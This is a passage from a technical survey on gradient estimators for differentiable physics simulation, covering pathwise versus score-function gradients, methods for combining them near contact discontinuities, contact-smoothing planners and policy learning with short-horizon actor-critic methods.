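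(∂loss/∂s_T) × J_T × J_{T−1} × … × J_{k+1} × (∂s_k/∂θ).

If every Jacobian stretches small differences by 10%, a chain of 100 steps multiplies them by about 14,000.

A simple example is the rule s_t = 1 − |1 − 2s_{t−1}|, which keeps a number between 0 and 1 and has slope 2 or −2. Let the starting value be θ + σε, with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05. After 20 steps, the derivative of the final value with respect to θ is ±2²⁰, or about a million in magnitude. The average final value barely depends on θ, so the positive and negative derivatives almost cancel on average, but their variance is about 10¹². The score-function estimate with a baseline of 1/2 has a variance of about 33, which doesn't increase with more steps.

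Here every draw has a steep slope, so even a small batch reveals the high variance. With the narrow ramp, most batches don't.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) relate this growth to the eigenvalues of the Jacobians, which describe how much a matrix stretches vectors in particular directions. If the largest eigenvalue typically has a magnitude above 1, the gradient tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps. They tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With a randomly initialized control network, many eigenvalues were above 1 and the gradients exploded. After they multiplied the initial weights by 0.01, many were close to 1 and the gradients stayed moderate.

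The expected loss was much smoother than one would guess from its pathwise gradients. Averaging the loss over random seeds removed most of the sharp curvature for runs of eight steps, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with run length. Metz and colleagues saw similar growth when they differentiated through the training of a small network and a simulation that packs disks into a box.

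In their experiments, optimizing Ant with gradients through all 400 steps never produced a useful controller, despite an extensive search over settings. Cutting the chain of derivatives at regular intervals produced a walking robot, but only for a narrow range of chain lengths. With shorter chains, the robot usually learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. Cutting the chain also biases the gradient, because it drops the longest products of derivatives. Gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's norm, did not work at any setting they tried.

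Suh and colleagues compared the pathwise and score-function estimators on a double pendulum, a chaotic system of two joined rods. As the simulation got longer, the variance of the pathwise estimate overtook that of the score-function estimate.

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) call the problem "the curse of chaos" in *PIPPS*. They studied a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, using a learned model of the cart to simulate 1,000 random runs at a time. Pathwise gradients were accurate at one setting of the controller parameters. At another setting, their variance was about 400,000 times larger, and the researchers calculated that an accurate estimate would take about 400 million runs.

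With the random seed fixed, the pathwise gradient was the exact slope of the average over 1,000 runs. That average had small, very steep fluctuations. Finite differences over a wider interval agreed with the score-function estimate, which suggests that the true objective was smooth.

### Weighting by inverse variance

Let g₁ be a pathwise estimate with variance v₁ and g₀ a score-function estimate with variance v₀, computed from independent samples. The combination

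g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀

has variance α²v₁ + (1 − α)²v₀. The derivative of this with respect to α is 2αv₁ − 2(1 − α)v₀, which is zero when

α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁).

This is *inverse-variance weighting*, because each estimate gets a weight proportional to one over its variance. The combined variance is v₀v₁/(v₀ + v₁), which is lower than either v₀ or v₁. For example, if v₁ = 1 and v₀ = 4, α and the combined variance are both 0.8. If the two estimates share samples, the formula also has to include their covariance.

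Parmas and colleagues use this rule inside a method called *total propagation*. A single weight for the whole gradient would waste useful information in a chaotic system, because a pathwise derivative can be accurate over a few steps even if it is useless over the whole run. Total propagation therefore works backwards from the last step:

1. It estimates the effect of the current state on later costs in both ways.
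2. It weights the two estimates by the inverse of their variances across the simulated runs.
3. It passes the combined estimate back to the previous step, which extends it by one more pathwise derivative.

With the cart controller at its chaotic setting, the full pathwise gradient had more than a million times the variance of the other estimators. Total propagation still used short stretches of pathwise derivatives to cut the variance of the score-function estimate by 10–50% with 250 runs or fewer.

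The table gives the share of 100 experiments in which the controller learned to swing up the pole. The first column lists the factor multiplying the variance of the system's noise.

| Noise | Pathwise | Score function | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| 1 | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| 16 | 11% | 45% | 40% |

Compared with the other estimators, the score-function estimator does worst at the lowest noise level, because its samples lie close together and their costs differ little. Multiplying the variance of the model's noise by 100 at that level raised the success rate of total propagation from 82% to 96%. On a unicycle-balancing task, the success rates were 80% for pathwise gradients, 47% for the score function and 94% for the combination.

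With a different cost function for the pole, the combination did worse than PILCO at the standard noise level, succeeding 48% of the time compared with 73%. PILCO is an older method that approximates the distribution of states by a normal distribution instead of sampling runs.

### When the sample variance is wrong

On the ramp with ν = 0.01, the pathwise variance v₁ is 39.7 and the score-function variance v₀, with a baseline of 1/2, is 0.091, so the correct weight α for the pathwise estimate is 0.002. But in the two-thirds of batches with no sample on the ramp, the sample variance of the pathwise estimates is 0, so the formula gives α = 1 and a combined gradient of 0. In the other batches, that sample variance is at least 100, and almost all the weight goes to the score-function estimate.

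The combined estimate averages about 0.33 × 0.399 = 0.13. Both estimators are unbiased here, but the combination is biased because the weights depend on the same draws as the pathwise estimate.

A slope in the objective can again give the gradient estimate the wrong sign. If the objective falls by an additional 0.2 per unit of x, a batch that misses the ramp gives a pathwise estimate of −0.2 with zero sample variance. With batches of 100, the combined estimate then averages about −0.07, although the true gradient is +0.199, so an optimizer would on average move away from better values.

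With 1,000 draws, only 2% of batches miss this ramp, and inverse-variance weighting works well. If the ramp is a tenth as wide, the share of batches that miss it goes back to 67%. Whether the weighting works depends on the expected number of draws per batch that land on the ramp, which is zero for a true jump at any batch size.

### The α-order estimator

Suh and colleagues add a check on the difference between the two estimates. Their *α-order estimator* chooses α between 0 and 1 to minimize

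α²v̂₁ + (1 − α)²v̂₀, subject to ε + αB ≤ γ.

Here v̂₁ and v̂₀ are sample variances, B is the distance ‖g₁ − g₀‖ between the two estimates, ε is a bound on the likely error of the score-function estimate, and γ is the largest error the user will accept.

The quantity to minimize is a parabola in α whose lowest point is the inverse-variance weight, α* = v̂₀/(v̂₀ + v̂₁). If α* satisfies the constraint, it is the answer. Otherwise the best choice is the largest weight allowed, so

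α = min(α*, (γ − ε)/B).

If ε is greater than γ, no weight satisfies the constraint and the method sets α to 0.

The accuracy guarantee follows from rewriting the error of the combined estimate as

g − ∇F = (g₀ − ∇F) + α(g₁ − g₀).

The error of the mixed estimate has length at most ε + αB, and so at most γ, whenever ε bounds the error of g₀. If that bound holds with 95% probability, so does the guarantee. The guarantee needs no assumption about the pathwise estimate, which can be biased by any amount. But the score-function estimate alone has an error of at most ε, which is no larger than γ. The benefit of mixing is lower variance, and the guarantee only limits the error it can add.

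To find ε, Suh and colleagues use a Bernstein inequality, which bounds how far an average of N random vectors is likely to be from its mean:

ε = √(2mL/N) + 2RL/(3N), with L = ln((d + 1)/p).

Here m is the mean squared length of a single estimate, R its largest deviation from the mean, d the number of parameters and p the probability that the bound fails. The value of m comes from the sample, but R has to be an educated guess because normal noise has no largest value. They describe the result as "not entirely rigorous" but found that it worked well in simulation.

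For the ramp, take N = 100, m = 0.25, R = 1 and p = 0.05, which gives ε = 0.16. Suppose a batch misses the ramp and the score-function estimate is 0.40. The inverse-variance weight is 1 and B is 0.40, so the result depends entirely on γ:

| γ | α | Combined estimate (true gradient 0.399) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The check has no effect if γ is even slightly larger than the gradient, and it rejects even an accurate pathwise estimate if γ is smaller than ε. γ has the same units as the gradient, so if all rewards are multiplied by 1,000, γ must be too.

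The corrected smoothing estimator needs no such threshold, though it may be noisier.

### Five tests with contact

Suh and colleagues tested their α-order estimator on five small problems. In *ball with wall*, a ball-throwing problem, optimization with pathwise gradients stalled where the distance was flat. Both the score-function and α-order estimators reached the best throw, and the α-order estimates had lower variance because they used pathwise gradients away from the jumps.

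In the *momentum transfer* problem, pathwise optimization had made the ball miss the bar. The α-order estimator moved most of its weight to the score function near the edge, and it converged to the same safe optimum as the score-function estimator.

In the *pushing* problem, a force moves one block into another, and the goal is to bring the second block to a target. A spring models the contact. Pathwise gradients did better with a soft spring (stiffness 10) and score-function gradients with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000). The α-order estimator gave most weight to the better gradient in each case.

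In the *friction* problem, one object drags another towards a target. Pathwise gradients improved performance faster at first, but it soon fell when the dragged object slid off. The other two estimators succeeded, and the α-order estimator did so slightly sooner.

In the *tennis* problem, a paddle with a 21-parameter controller has to bounce a ball to a target. The controller trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls. Both alternatives found a working controller, and the α-order estimator was again slightly faster.

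The choice of estimator often changed which solution the optimizer reached, not just how fast it got there. Suh and colleagues argue that this also happens with functions that are continuous but very steep. In theory, the optimizer should only converge slowly on these functions, because the pathwise estimator is unbiased but has high variance. With finite batches, however, it behaves as if the function had a jump.

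### A test based on function values

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reran all five problems, starting from the published code, in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They confirmed that inverse-variance weighting, the subject of earlier work led by Parmas, fails near jumps. On the ball with wall, it remained biased near collisions even with 1,000 samples, and on friction and tennis, optimization stalled.

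The α-order estimator did avoid those failures, but its threshold needed very different values:

| Problem | γ used by Onoda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ball with wall (1,000 samples) | 0.005 |
| Momentum transfer | 0.2 |
| Pushing, soft contact | 1,000 |
| Tennis | 1,000 |
| Friction | 30,000 |
| Pushing, stiff contact | 10⁸ |

Some of this range probably reflects the units of the cost in each problem. But the right γ also depends on the batch size. With three samples per step on soft pushing, the α-order estimator with γ = 1,000 relied on noisy score-function estimates and converged slowly. It needed a γ above about 50,000 to perform well.

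Onoda and colleagues propose a different check, called *Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient* (DDCG). It uses the fact that if a function's value varies a lot over the sampled region, its slope must either be large on average or vary too. The test is

v̂₁ + ε_v ≥ 2(1 − c)V/σ² − 2‖ḡ₁‖²,

where V is the sample variance of the function's values, ḡ₁ the average pathwise gradient, ε_v an allowance for sampling error in v̂₁, and c a setting between 0 and 1. If the inequality holds, DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting. If not, it uses only the score-function estimate.

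The formula comes from a quadratic function. With one variable, let f(x) = ax + Lx²/2, where x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The slope a + Lx has mean a and variance L²σ², and the value of f has variance a²σ² + L²σ⁴/2. Therefore

2V/σ² − 2a² = L²σ²,

which is exactly the variance of the slope. With c = 0 and no sampling error, a quadratic passes with both sides equal. Other functions with finite slope variance pass too if they have no jumps, because higher-order terms add at least as much to the left side as to the right. A clear failure therefore points to a jump or to steep slopes that the batch missed.

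If no draw in a batch lands on the ramp, the slopes, their sample variance and a standard chi-squared allowance for error are all 0. The values of f still vary, with V ≈ 0.25, because draws fall on both sides of the rise from 0 to 1. With c = 0.3, the right side of the test is 2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.35, so the test fails and DDCG discards the pathwise estimate.

One practical advantage of the test over the α-order check is that c doesn't need to change when the rewards are rescaled. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000, for example, multiplies both sides by a million. Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 throughout and found almost the same optimization results for any value from 0.1 to 0.9.

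DDCG's check also needs fewer samples in high dimensions because it doesn't use noisy score-function estimates to detect a jump. For a linear reward with d parameters, the α-order check needs about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples as DDCG's to measure its statistic with the same relative precision. The measured ratio was 65.5 with 128 parameters. These ratios apply only to the test statistics, and Onoda and colleagues caution that they don't imply a similar gain in optimization.

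A function with a jump can still pass the test if its slope varies enough elsewhere. For example, at θ = 0 and σ = 1, the slope of f(x) = H(x) + 0.6x² has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.44, and V is 0.97. With c = 0.3, the right side is 1.36, so the test passes. Inverse-variance weighting, with the average of f as the baseline, then gives the pathwise estimate a weight of about 0.72. The combined estimate averages 0.11, although the true gradient is 0.399. Setting c = 0 would detect this jump, but it would also discard many good pathwise estimates because of sampling error. On the ball with wall, the test detected the largest change in cost at every value of c below 1, but missed a milder jump at some values.

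DDCG matched or outperformed the α-order estimator on the five problems, and it needed no adjustment for small batches. In stiff pushing, both methods chose weights close to those of inverse-variance weighting and optimized successfully. Onoda and colleagues had expected the stiff spring to cause bias, but concluded that it caused variance instead. Suh and colleagues had also used this problem as an example of high variance. A stiff spring behaves differently from the narrow ramp if many sampled runs involve contact, because the batch then contains the steep slopes and its sample variance reflects them.

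### Weighting each action separately

Onoda and colleagues then moved to three standard control tasks: CartPole, the one-legged robot Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For these they developed *IVW-H*, which uses inverse-variance weighting without testing for jumps. At each time step, it measures the variance of both gradient estimates across many robots simulated in parallel, and calculates a separate weight for each component of the action, such as the torque at one joint, from that component's variances. It uses these weights to combine the two gradients with respect to the actions, then backpropagates the result through the control network.

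Using a separate weight for each action helps when the pathwise gradient is accurate for some actions and noisy for others. Suppose its variance is 1 for one action and 100 for another, and the score-function variance is 10 for both. The best single weight gives a total variance of 16.7, while separate pathwise weights of 0.91 and 0.09 reduce it to 10. The simulated robots also provide the samples for measuring the variances, so the method takes about as long as using pathwise gradients alone.

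Onoda and colleagues made contact harder to differentiate by multiplying its stiffness by 50 for Hopper and by 10 for Ant. They compared IVW-H with ordinary inverse-variance weighting, the α-order estimator, the two basic estimators and GIPPO, which reduces the influence of unreliable simulator gradients.

- On CartPole, all the methods except the score-function estimator reached similar rewards.
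- On Hopper, the score-function estimator did better than the pathwise one, and GIPPO failed to learn. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting and the α-order estimator did well, and IVW-H did better still.
- On Ant, IVW-H earned the highest reward. Ordinary weighting, the α-order estimator and GIPPO came next, well ahead of either basic estimator.

With the original contact stiffness, GIPPO and ordinary inverse-variance weighting both learned reliably on Hopper and Ant, and IVW-H performed as well as ordinary weighting or slightly better.

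### Does bias or variance matter more?

Suh and colleagues present bias, including empirical bias, as a central reason pathwise gradients fail in contact problems. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance matters more in the standard benchmarks. Their main evidence is a sweep of γ from 10 to 10⁶ on the stiffened Hopper and Ant. Larger values, which relax the check for bias, generally gave better results, and no value consistently beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting. If empirical bias had been the main obstacle, some intermediate value should have helped.

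Another possible explanation is that the α-order check didn't improve training because it couldn't detect bias, which may still have been present. The check relies on a noisy score-function estimate, which makes it a poor detector when there are many parameters, according to Onoda and colleagues' own analysis. Running DDCG on Hopper and Ant would have been a more direct test, but they left it out because ordinary weighting already worked well. The success of IVW-H is better evidence for their conclusion, since it learned both tasks with no protection against empirical bias.

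Suh and colleagues can use the five small problems to establish what bias does, because they know where the jumps are and can compare each estimate with an accurate reference gradient. However, they designed several of the problems to isolate a jump. In the ball with wall, for example, a single collision determines most of the result. The five problems are therefore not evidence of how often such jumps matter elsewhere.

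Hopper and Ant are better evidence about ordinary robot training, where many contacts affect the reward and no single contact necessarily dominates. But a higher reward shows only that a method learns better, not how much of the remaining gradient error is bias. The training also uses a learned prediction of future rewards, which may smooth out some of the jumps before they reach the pathwise estimator. All three tasks provide little evidence about tasks such as tennis, where a small change in one contact can decide between success and failure, because they reward balance or steady movement.

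## Planning motions through contact

A motion planner searches for a sequence of commands, such as the joint positions of a robot hand at each of 100 time steps, that moves an object to its goal at low cost. With a simulator of the robot and the object, it can differentiate the cost with respect to every command. But contact makes these derivatives hard to use, because they are zero before the robot touches the object and change abruptly when it does.

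In their 2021 work on bundled gradients, Suh and colleagues show both problems with two boxes on a line. One is a robot, which a spring pulls towards a commanded position u. The other is a free box at position x. If u falls short of x, the free box stays where it is. Otherwise it moves by

(u − x)/(1 + c),

where c = m/(h²k) depends on the free box's mass m, the spring's stiffness k and the length h of the time step. With c = 1, the derivative of the box's position with respect to the command is 0 until the boxes touch and 0.5 afterwards. A planner that starts 1 cm short gets no hint that pushing further would move the box.

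This function has a kink, so averaging its slopes over noise gives an unbiased estimate. If the command has normal noise with σ = 1 cm, the boxes touch in 16% of samples from 1 cm away, and the average slope is 0.079. From 5 cm away, the average slope is about 0.0000001, so the noise has to be wide enough for samples to reach the box.

Contact also produces real jumps. A finger that slides past the corner of a box suddenly pushes in a different direction, and friction can drop sharply once a stuck object starts to slide.

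### Three models of contact

The simplest contact model lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a spring, usually damped. This makes the motion continuous, but realistic contact needs a very stiff spring. A 1 kg body that hits an undamped spring of stiffness 1,000,000 N/m stays in contact for π√(m/k), or about 3 milliseconds, so a simulator with a 2-millisecond step covers the whole collision in one or two steps. MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator, has a related model in which the available contact force grows with the overlap.

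A second model reverses the velocity at the instant of impact, so it needs no spring. The derivative then has to include the effect of the parameters on the time of impact. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* notes that the formulas for this effect are valid for isolated impacts whose order doesn't change. Grazing and simultaneous impacts need separate treatment.

The third model uses *complementarity constraints*. At each contact, the gap and the contact force are both at least zero, and their product is zero, so the bodies are either touching or apart with no force between them. With friction, touching bodies either stick or slide. The simulator solves for all the forces together, which lets it take long time steps.

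To differentiate this model, software usually holds each contact in its current mode (apart, sticking or sliding). The resulting derivative is correct for small changes but doesn't show how the system would behave in another mode. Trying every combination of modes is rarely practical. Turning an object in a robot hand can involve trillions of combinations, according to *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022).

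### Averaging derivatives inside a planner

A *bundled gradient* is the average of the derivatives at randomly perturbed states and commands. Suh and colleagues use it to build a linear model of each time step, which predicts how the next state responds to small changes. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the current commands.
2. At each time step, average the derivatives over 100 perturbed copies of that step.
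3. Use the linear models to find the best remaining commands, apply the first one in the original simulator, and continue from the resulting state.
4. Reduce the noise and start again.

Because step 3 runs the original simulator, the planned motion always obeys the unsmoothed contact model.

In two tasks, pushing a box and tipping one over, the robot wasn't touching the box at the start. The optimizer made no progress with exact derivatives but steadily lowered the cost with bundled gradients. When a two-fingered hand started in contact with an object, exact derivatives lowered the cost but made the optimizer unstable as the contacts changed.

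Averaged derivatives still miss the jumps at corners and in friction. In these cases, the planner can use least squares to fit its linear models to sampled next states, which requires no derivatives. The researchers were surprised that this did about as well as averaging derivatives, and sometimes better.

### Random noise or a barrier

Planners can also smooth contact without sampling. Pang and colleagues use a *log barrier* in place of the rule that bodies can't overlap. This is a cost that grows without limit as the gap between two bodies closes. It acts like a repulsive force inversely proportional to the gap, so the robot can push an object before touching it.

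In the two-box example, let s = u − x be the distance by which the command passes the free box. The true movement is max(s, 0)/(1 + c), and the barrier changes it to

½(s + √(s² + 4κ))/(1 + c),

where κ sets the strength of the barrier. This is exactly the average movement when s has random noise w with density 2κ/(w² + 4κ)^(3/2). Pang and colleagues prove the equivalence for a cart and a wall. For systems with friction they show only that the two kinds of smoothing behave similarly.

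The barrier's equivalent noise has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. With c = 1 and κ = 0.25 cm², the slope at a distance of 1 cm is 0.073, close to the 0.079 that normal noise gives. At 5 cm it is still 0.005, tens of thousands of times larger than with normal noise.

Pang and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, all starting with the robot in contact. The table gives the average of the lowest costs over five runs, with the computing time in brackets.

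| Method | Push a box | Turn a disc with two fingers | Turn a ball in a 16-joint hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 11.7 (2 s) | 26.6 (5 s) | 5.8 (20 s) |
| Averaged derivatives | 11.7 (5 s) | 17.9 (23 s) | 8.4 (40 s) |
| Fit to sampled states | 12.9 (5 s) | 18.3 (12 s) | 28.2 (34 s) |
| Exact derivatives | 31.6 (2 s) | 18.5 (6 s) | 44.7 (13 s) |

Exact derivatives did well only on the disc, a task with few contact changes. Fitting to sampled states did poorly on the 16-joint hand, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the high variance of such estimates in many dimensions. The barrier needs no samples and was the fastest of the smoothing methods, but it gave the worst result on the disc.

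### From local slopes to a global search

Smoothing doesn't remove every local minimum. To turn a ball by 180 degrees, a hand has to let go and take a new grip, and small improvements to a single motion seldom produce that change of grip. Pang and colleagues therefore use the smoothed derivatives inside a *rapidly exploring random tree*, a search method that grows a tree of reachable positions from the starting point.

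The search repeatedly picks a random target position for the object, finds the nearest position already in the tree, and takes a step from there towards the target. Ordinary distance is a poor measure of "nearest", because an object may move easily in one direction and hardly at all in another. Pang and colleagues measure distance by

½(q − μ)ᵀ(BBᵀ + γI)⁻¹(q − μ),

where q is the target, μ the object's predicted position if the command doesn't change, B the smoothed derivative of the object's position with respect to the commands, and γ a small constant. Suppose a unit of command moves the object 0.5 cm forwards but only 0.1 cm sideways. Ignoring γ, a target 1 cm ahead is at distance 2, and one 1 cm to the side is at distance 50.

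The search uses the smoothed model to choose the command, but the original contact model to compute the new position. At random intervals, it also moves the hand directly to a new grip, which works only if the object stays in place when the hand lets go. A final stage adds collision-free motions between grips and smooths the path.

The planner turned objects in a hand, picked up a plate by pushing it against a wall, opened a door and placed a pen. Each plan took about a minute on an ordinary processor. Earlier work had used lengthy reinforcement learning for similar tasks. Two robot arms also carried out a plan to rotate a bucket.

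### Why smaller time steps help springs but not ideal impacts

Smoothing addresses derivatives that are correct but uninformative. A simulator can also return wrong derivatives because it advances time in steps. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, demonstrate this with a single point. (Anselm Paulus is not the Paulus of the Gumbel-Softmax work.)

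The point starts at height q₀, moves down at speed 1 without gravity, bounces off the floor and moves up until time T. With an ideal bounce, it falls for q₀ seconds and rises for T − q₀, so its final height is T − q₀ and the derivative of that height with respect to q₀ is −1.

A simple simulator with N steps of length h reverses the velocity after it first finds the point below the floor. If this happens after n steps, the final height is

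q₀ − nh + (N − n)h = q₀ + (N − 2n)h.

Automatic differentiation treats n as fixed and returns a derivative of +1, which has the wrong sign. With h = 0.1 and T = 2, raising q₀ from 0.55 to 0.58 raises the simulated height from 1.35 to 1.38, while the true height falls from 1.45 to 1.42. When q₀ reaches 0.6, n increases by one and the simulated height drops abruptly by 0.2.

The missing part of the slope is again a boundary term. There is one jump of −2h for every h of starting height, so the jumps contribute −2 and the total slope is 1 − 2 = −1. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller and more frequent but leave the slope between them at +1, so the simulated heights converge to the true ones but the derivatives do not. Splitting the step at the exact moment of impact corrects the derivatives.

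With a damped spring of stiffness 50, the bounce lasts about 0.45 seconds and the point leaves at 80% of its original speed, so the true derivative is −0.80. The simulator's error comes from rounding the contact time to whole steps, and one second after the bounce it is at most about 40h. Reducing the step size h from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore lowers this bound from 0.4 to 0.04.

Using tiny steps throughout a simulation would take too much time and memory. Paulus and colleagues instead add *adaptive integration* to MJX, a version of MuJoCo that supports automatic differentiation, and call the result DiffMJX. DiffMJX computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy. It accepts the step if the results agree closely and otherwise tries a different step length, so it takes short steps during a collision and long ones in free flight. For a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error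 by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

Some errors remained because the collision detector itself branches. For example, it treats a cylinder lying parallel to a surface as a separate case. Paulus and colleagues replaced such branches with smooth blends.

### Contact forces in the backward pass only

Even accurate derivatives are zero when nothing touches. If a billiard ball misses its target, a small change in the shot usually leaves the target ball where it was. DiffMJX can add small repulsive forces, called *contacts from distance*, between nearby bodies. In the forward simulation, these forces would make a walking robot hover above the ground, so DiffMJX uses them only in the backward pass, like a straight-through estimator. The missed shot then has a gradient that points towards a hit.

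Paulus and colleagues tested both additions by estimating the side length of a real 10 cm cube from 550 recorded tosses. MJX with the smoothed collision detector came within about 5% of the true length, but training stalled or slowed severely when the initial guess was 6 or 14 cm. Adding contacts from distance fixed this, and adaptive integration made the final estimate considerably more accurate.

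The choice of which contact rules to relax matters too. *DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) plans motions for a simulated 45 kg four-legged robot. With exact derivatives, a foot that is stuck to the ground stays stuck in the linear model. Relaxing only the rule about gaps and forces gives the optimizer information about how the foot could lift, but not about how it could slide. DiffContact therefore relaxes the friction rule as well, again only in the backward pass.

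In one test, the robot had to move sideways while two feet were stuck. From the same starting plan, 25 iterations reduced the objective from 116 to 98 with exact derivatives, to 95 with the partial relaxation and to 39 with the full one. Only the full relaxation moved the stuck rear foot, first by sliding it. When the robot had to keep standing while being pulled, it withstood an average force of 81 newtons with exact derivatives, 107 with the partial relaxation and 272 with the full one.

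### When a smoothed plan meets real contact

A planner that uses smoothed physics in the forward simulation may rely on forces that don't exist. In the two-box example with the barrier, a robot commanded to stop 1 cm short of the free box still moves it by 1 mm in the simulation. If the robot follows at that distance for 100 steps, the simulated box travels about 10 cm, while the real one doesn't move.

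Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, keep the smoothed model but calculate how wrong it can be. Their theorem states that the true next state equals

smoothed next state + Σ Eᵢwᵢ, with each wᵢ between 1 and 2,

where Eᵢ is −κ times the derivative, with respect to κ, of the smoothed movement caused by contact i. A planner can compute Eᵢ without simulating the true contact. For the two boxes, E is −κ/[(1 + c)√(s² + 4κ)]. With c = 1 and κ = 0.25 cm², the free box moves as follows:

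| Command | Smoothed movement | Range for true movement | True movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm short | 1.0 mm | −0.7 to 0.2 mm | 0 |
| At the box | 2.5 mm | 0 to 1.25 mm | 0 |
| 1 cm past | 6.0 mm | 4.3 to 5.2 mm | 5.0 mm |

The range never includes the smoothed value, because smoothing always adds force. Planning with the middle of the range instead would steer the robot away from the box for some commands that stop well short of it, because the midpoint's slope is negative there.

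The planner then carries these ranges forward through time to get a "tube" of possible motions around the plan. It chooses the plan together with a feedback rule that corrects the commands as the real motion departs from the plan. Every motion in the tube must satisfy the constraints, such as keeping the object on the table. In the pushing example, the planner compensates by aiming past the goal in the smoothed model.

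Li and Chou compared their planner with an earlier one that also uses smoothed physics but limits each update with a rule of thumb about contact forces. In 1,000 simulated bucket-moving problems, the earlier planner violated a constraint in 3.1% of runs, and theirs in none. Their planner's average position error was slightly lower, at 14.5 cm compared with 15.2 cm, and both planners took a little under 90 seconds. With frequent replanning, the earlier planner's violation rate fell to 1.2%.

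Another variant used the true simulator in the forward pass and smoothed derivatives in the backward pass. In the example, the bucket fell off the table. The forward simulation was right, but the biased derivatives didn't correctly translate the limits on the bucket's position into limits on the commands. Smoothing only the backward pass can therefore find good motions, but it doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

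Li and Chou prove the guarantee only for contacts that don't affect one another, though numerical checks on the bucket task suggest that it also holds when the interactions are weak. The model assumes slow motion, and the tube doesn't cover errors in mass, friction or shape, or the error from smoothing sharp corners. In a task with a square box, the planner needed that smoothing to get near the goal, and the motion then left the tube. Planning can also be slow. Turning a cube by 90 degrees in a 16-joint hand took 610 seconds to plan, with final errors of 9 mm and 2.2 degrees.

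### Planning from sampled motions alone

A planner can also simulate many random command sequences and use only their costs. *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) adds noise εₖ to the current commands, simulates each version to get a cost Sₖ, and shifts the commands by a weighted average of the noise. The weights are proportional to exp(−Sₖ/λ), where λ controls how much more weight low-cost sequences get.

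Suppose λ = 1 and three samples change a command by +2, +1 and −1 cm, with costs of 1, 2 and 5. The weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the command moves by +1.69 cm. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, then with many samples this shift equals σ² times the gradient of

log E[exp(−S/λ)],

where the average is over the noisy commands. MPPI is thus a score-function method for a smoothed objective, so it tolerates jumps but needs more samples as the number of commands grows.

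The *cross-entropy method* keeps the best samples and fits a new sampling distribution to them. Suh and colleagues found that their bundled-gradient planner converged faster than this method on every problem they tried. But on box pushing with a poor starting guess, the cross-entropy method did better than exact derivatives.

More recently, Paulus and colleagues compared gradient-based planning with *predictive sampling*, which runs the sampled plan with the lowest objective value. Both planners planned 256 steps ahead and replanned during the motion. The gradient planner made 32 updates per plan, and the sampling planner tried 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences. The tasks used either a simulated hand with 39 muscles or a pair of arms, one of which had 63 muscles.

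| Task | Gradients | Gradients with contacts from distance | Predictive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two balls in the hand | Solved | Solved | Struggled |
| Hit a ball with a racket, then catch it | Failed | Solved | Came close |
| Turn a cube in the hand | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Turn a cube on a table | Turned it, but off target | Solved | Turned it, but off target |

Plain gradients failed on the racket task because the ball initially missed both hands. Sampling found the racket stroke easily, since that required controlling only one arm with relatively few joints, but it had trouble holding the ball steady with the muscle-driven hand. In the two in-hand tasks, gravity already kept the objects in contact with the hand, so contacts from distance made little difference.

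These results don't show that gradients would beat MPPI, which combines information from many samples instead of keeping only one. The tasks also favour gradients, because each has dozens of muscles to control. The gradient planner needed two safeguards. It clipped very large gradients, and because an update often made the plan worse, it recorded how all 32 versions of each plan scored in simulation and ran the best one.

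## Learning control policies in differentiable simulators

The planners in the last section compute one motion at a time. A *policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that chooses an action for whatever state the robot is in. It has to work in thousands of situations, and training it can take billions of simulated steps.

### Two ways to train a policy

Most researchers train robot policies with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a score-function method that can treat the simulator as a black box. PPO simulates many robots in parallel with random actions. It multiplies the score of each action by its *advantage*, the amount by which the later rewards exceed a learned baseline. It then makes several updates from the same batch and limits how far they can change the action probabilities.

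*Backpropagation through time* applies the pathwise method to a whole simulated run. One run gives a derivative for every component of every action, whereas PPO gets a single number per action, so backpropagation usually needs far fewer runs per update.

The backward pass needs the details of every simulated step, in reverse order. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* explains that this pass takes about as much computation as a few simulations, however many weights the policy has, but the stored data grow with the length of the run. Checkpointing stores only occasional states and recomputes the steps between them. With a checkpoint every 32 steps, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 63 steps' worth of data in memory at once, but the program must simulate the run twice. By comparison, PPO stores only observations, actions and rewards.

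Computing derivatives slows some simulators more than others. When Kim and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with their DiffContact gradients on a desktop processor, each sample took about twice as long as a PPO sample once all the processor's cores were busy. *∇PO* (2026) presents NablaEngine, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. It advances 4,096 humanoid robots by one control step in 1.23 milliseconds without derivatives and 1.78 milliseconds with them.

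### A short window and a learned value function

Derivatives through a long run can explode. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) introduced the *short-horizon actor-critic* (SHAC) to avoid this. SHAC cuts each run into short windows, typically of 32 steps, and differentiates only within a window. A learned value function, the *critic*, stands in for all later rewards. For a window of N steps, the objective is

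r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(N−1) r_(N−1) + γ^N V(s_N),

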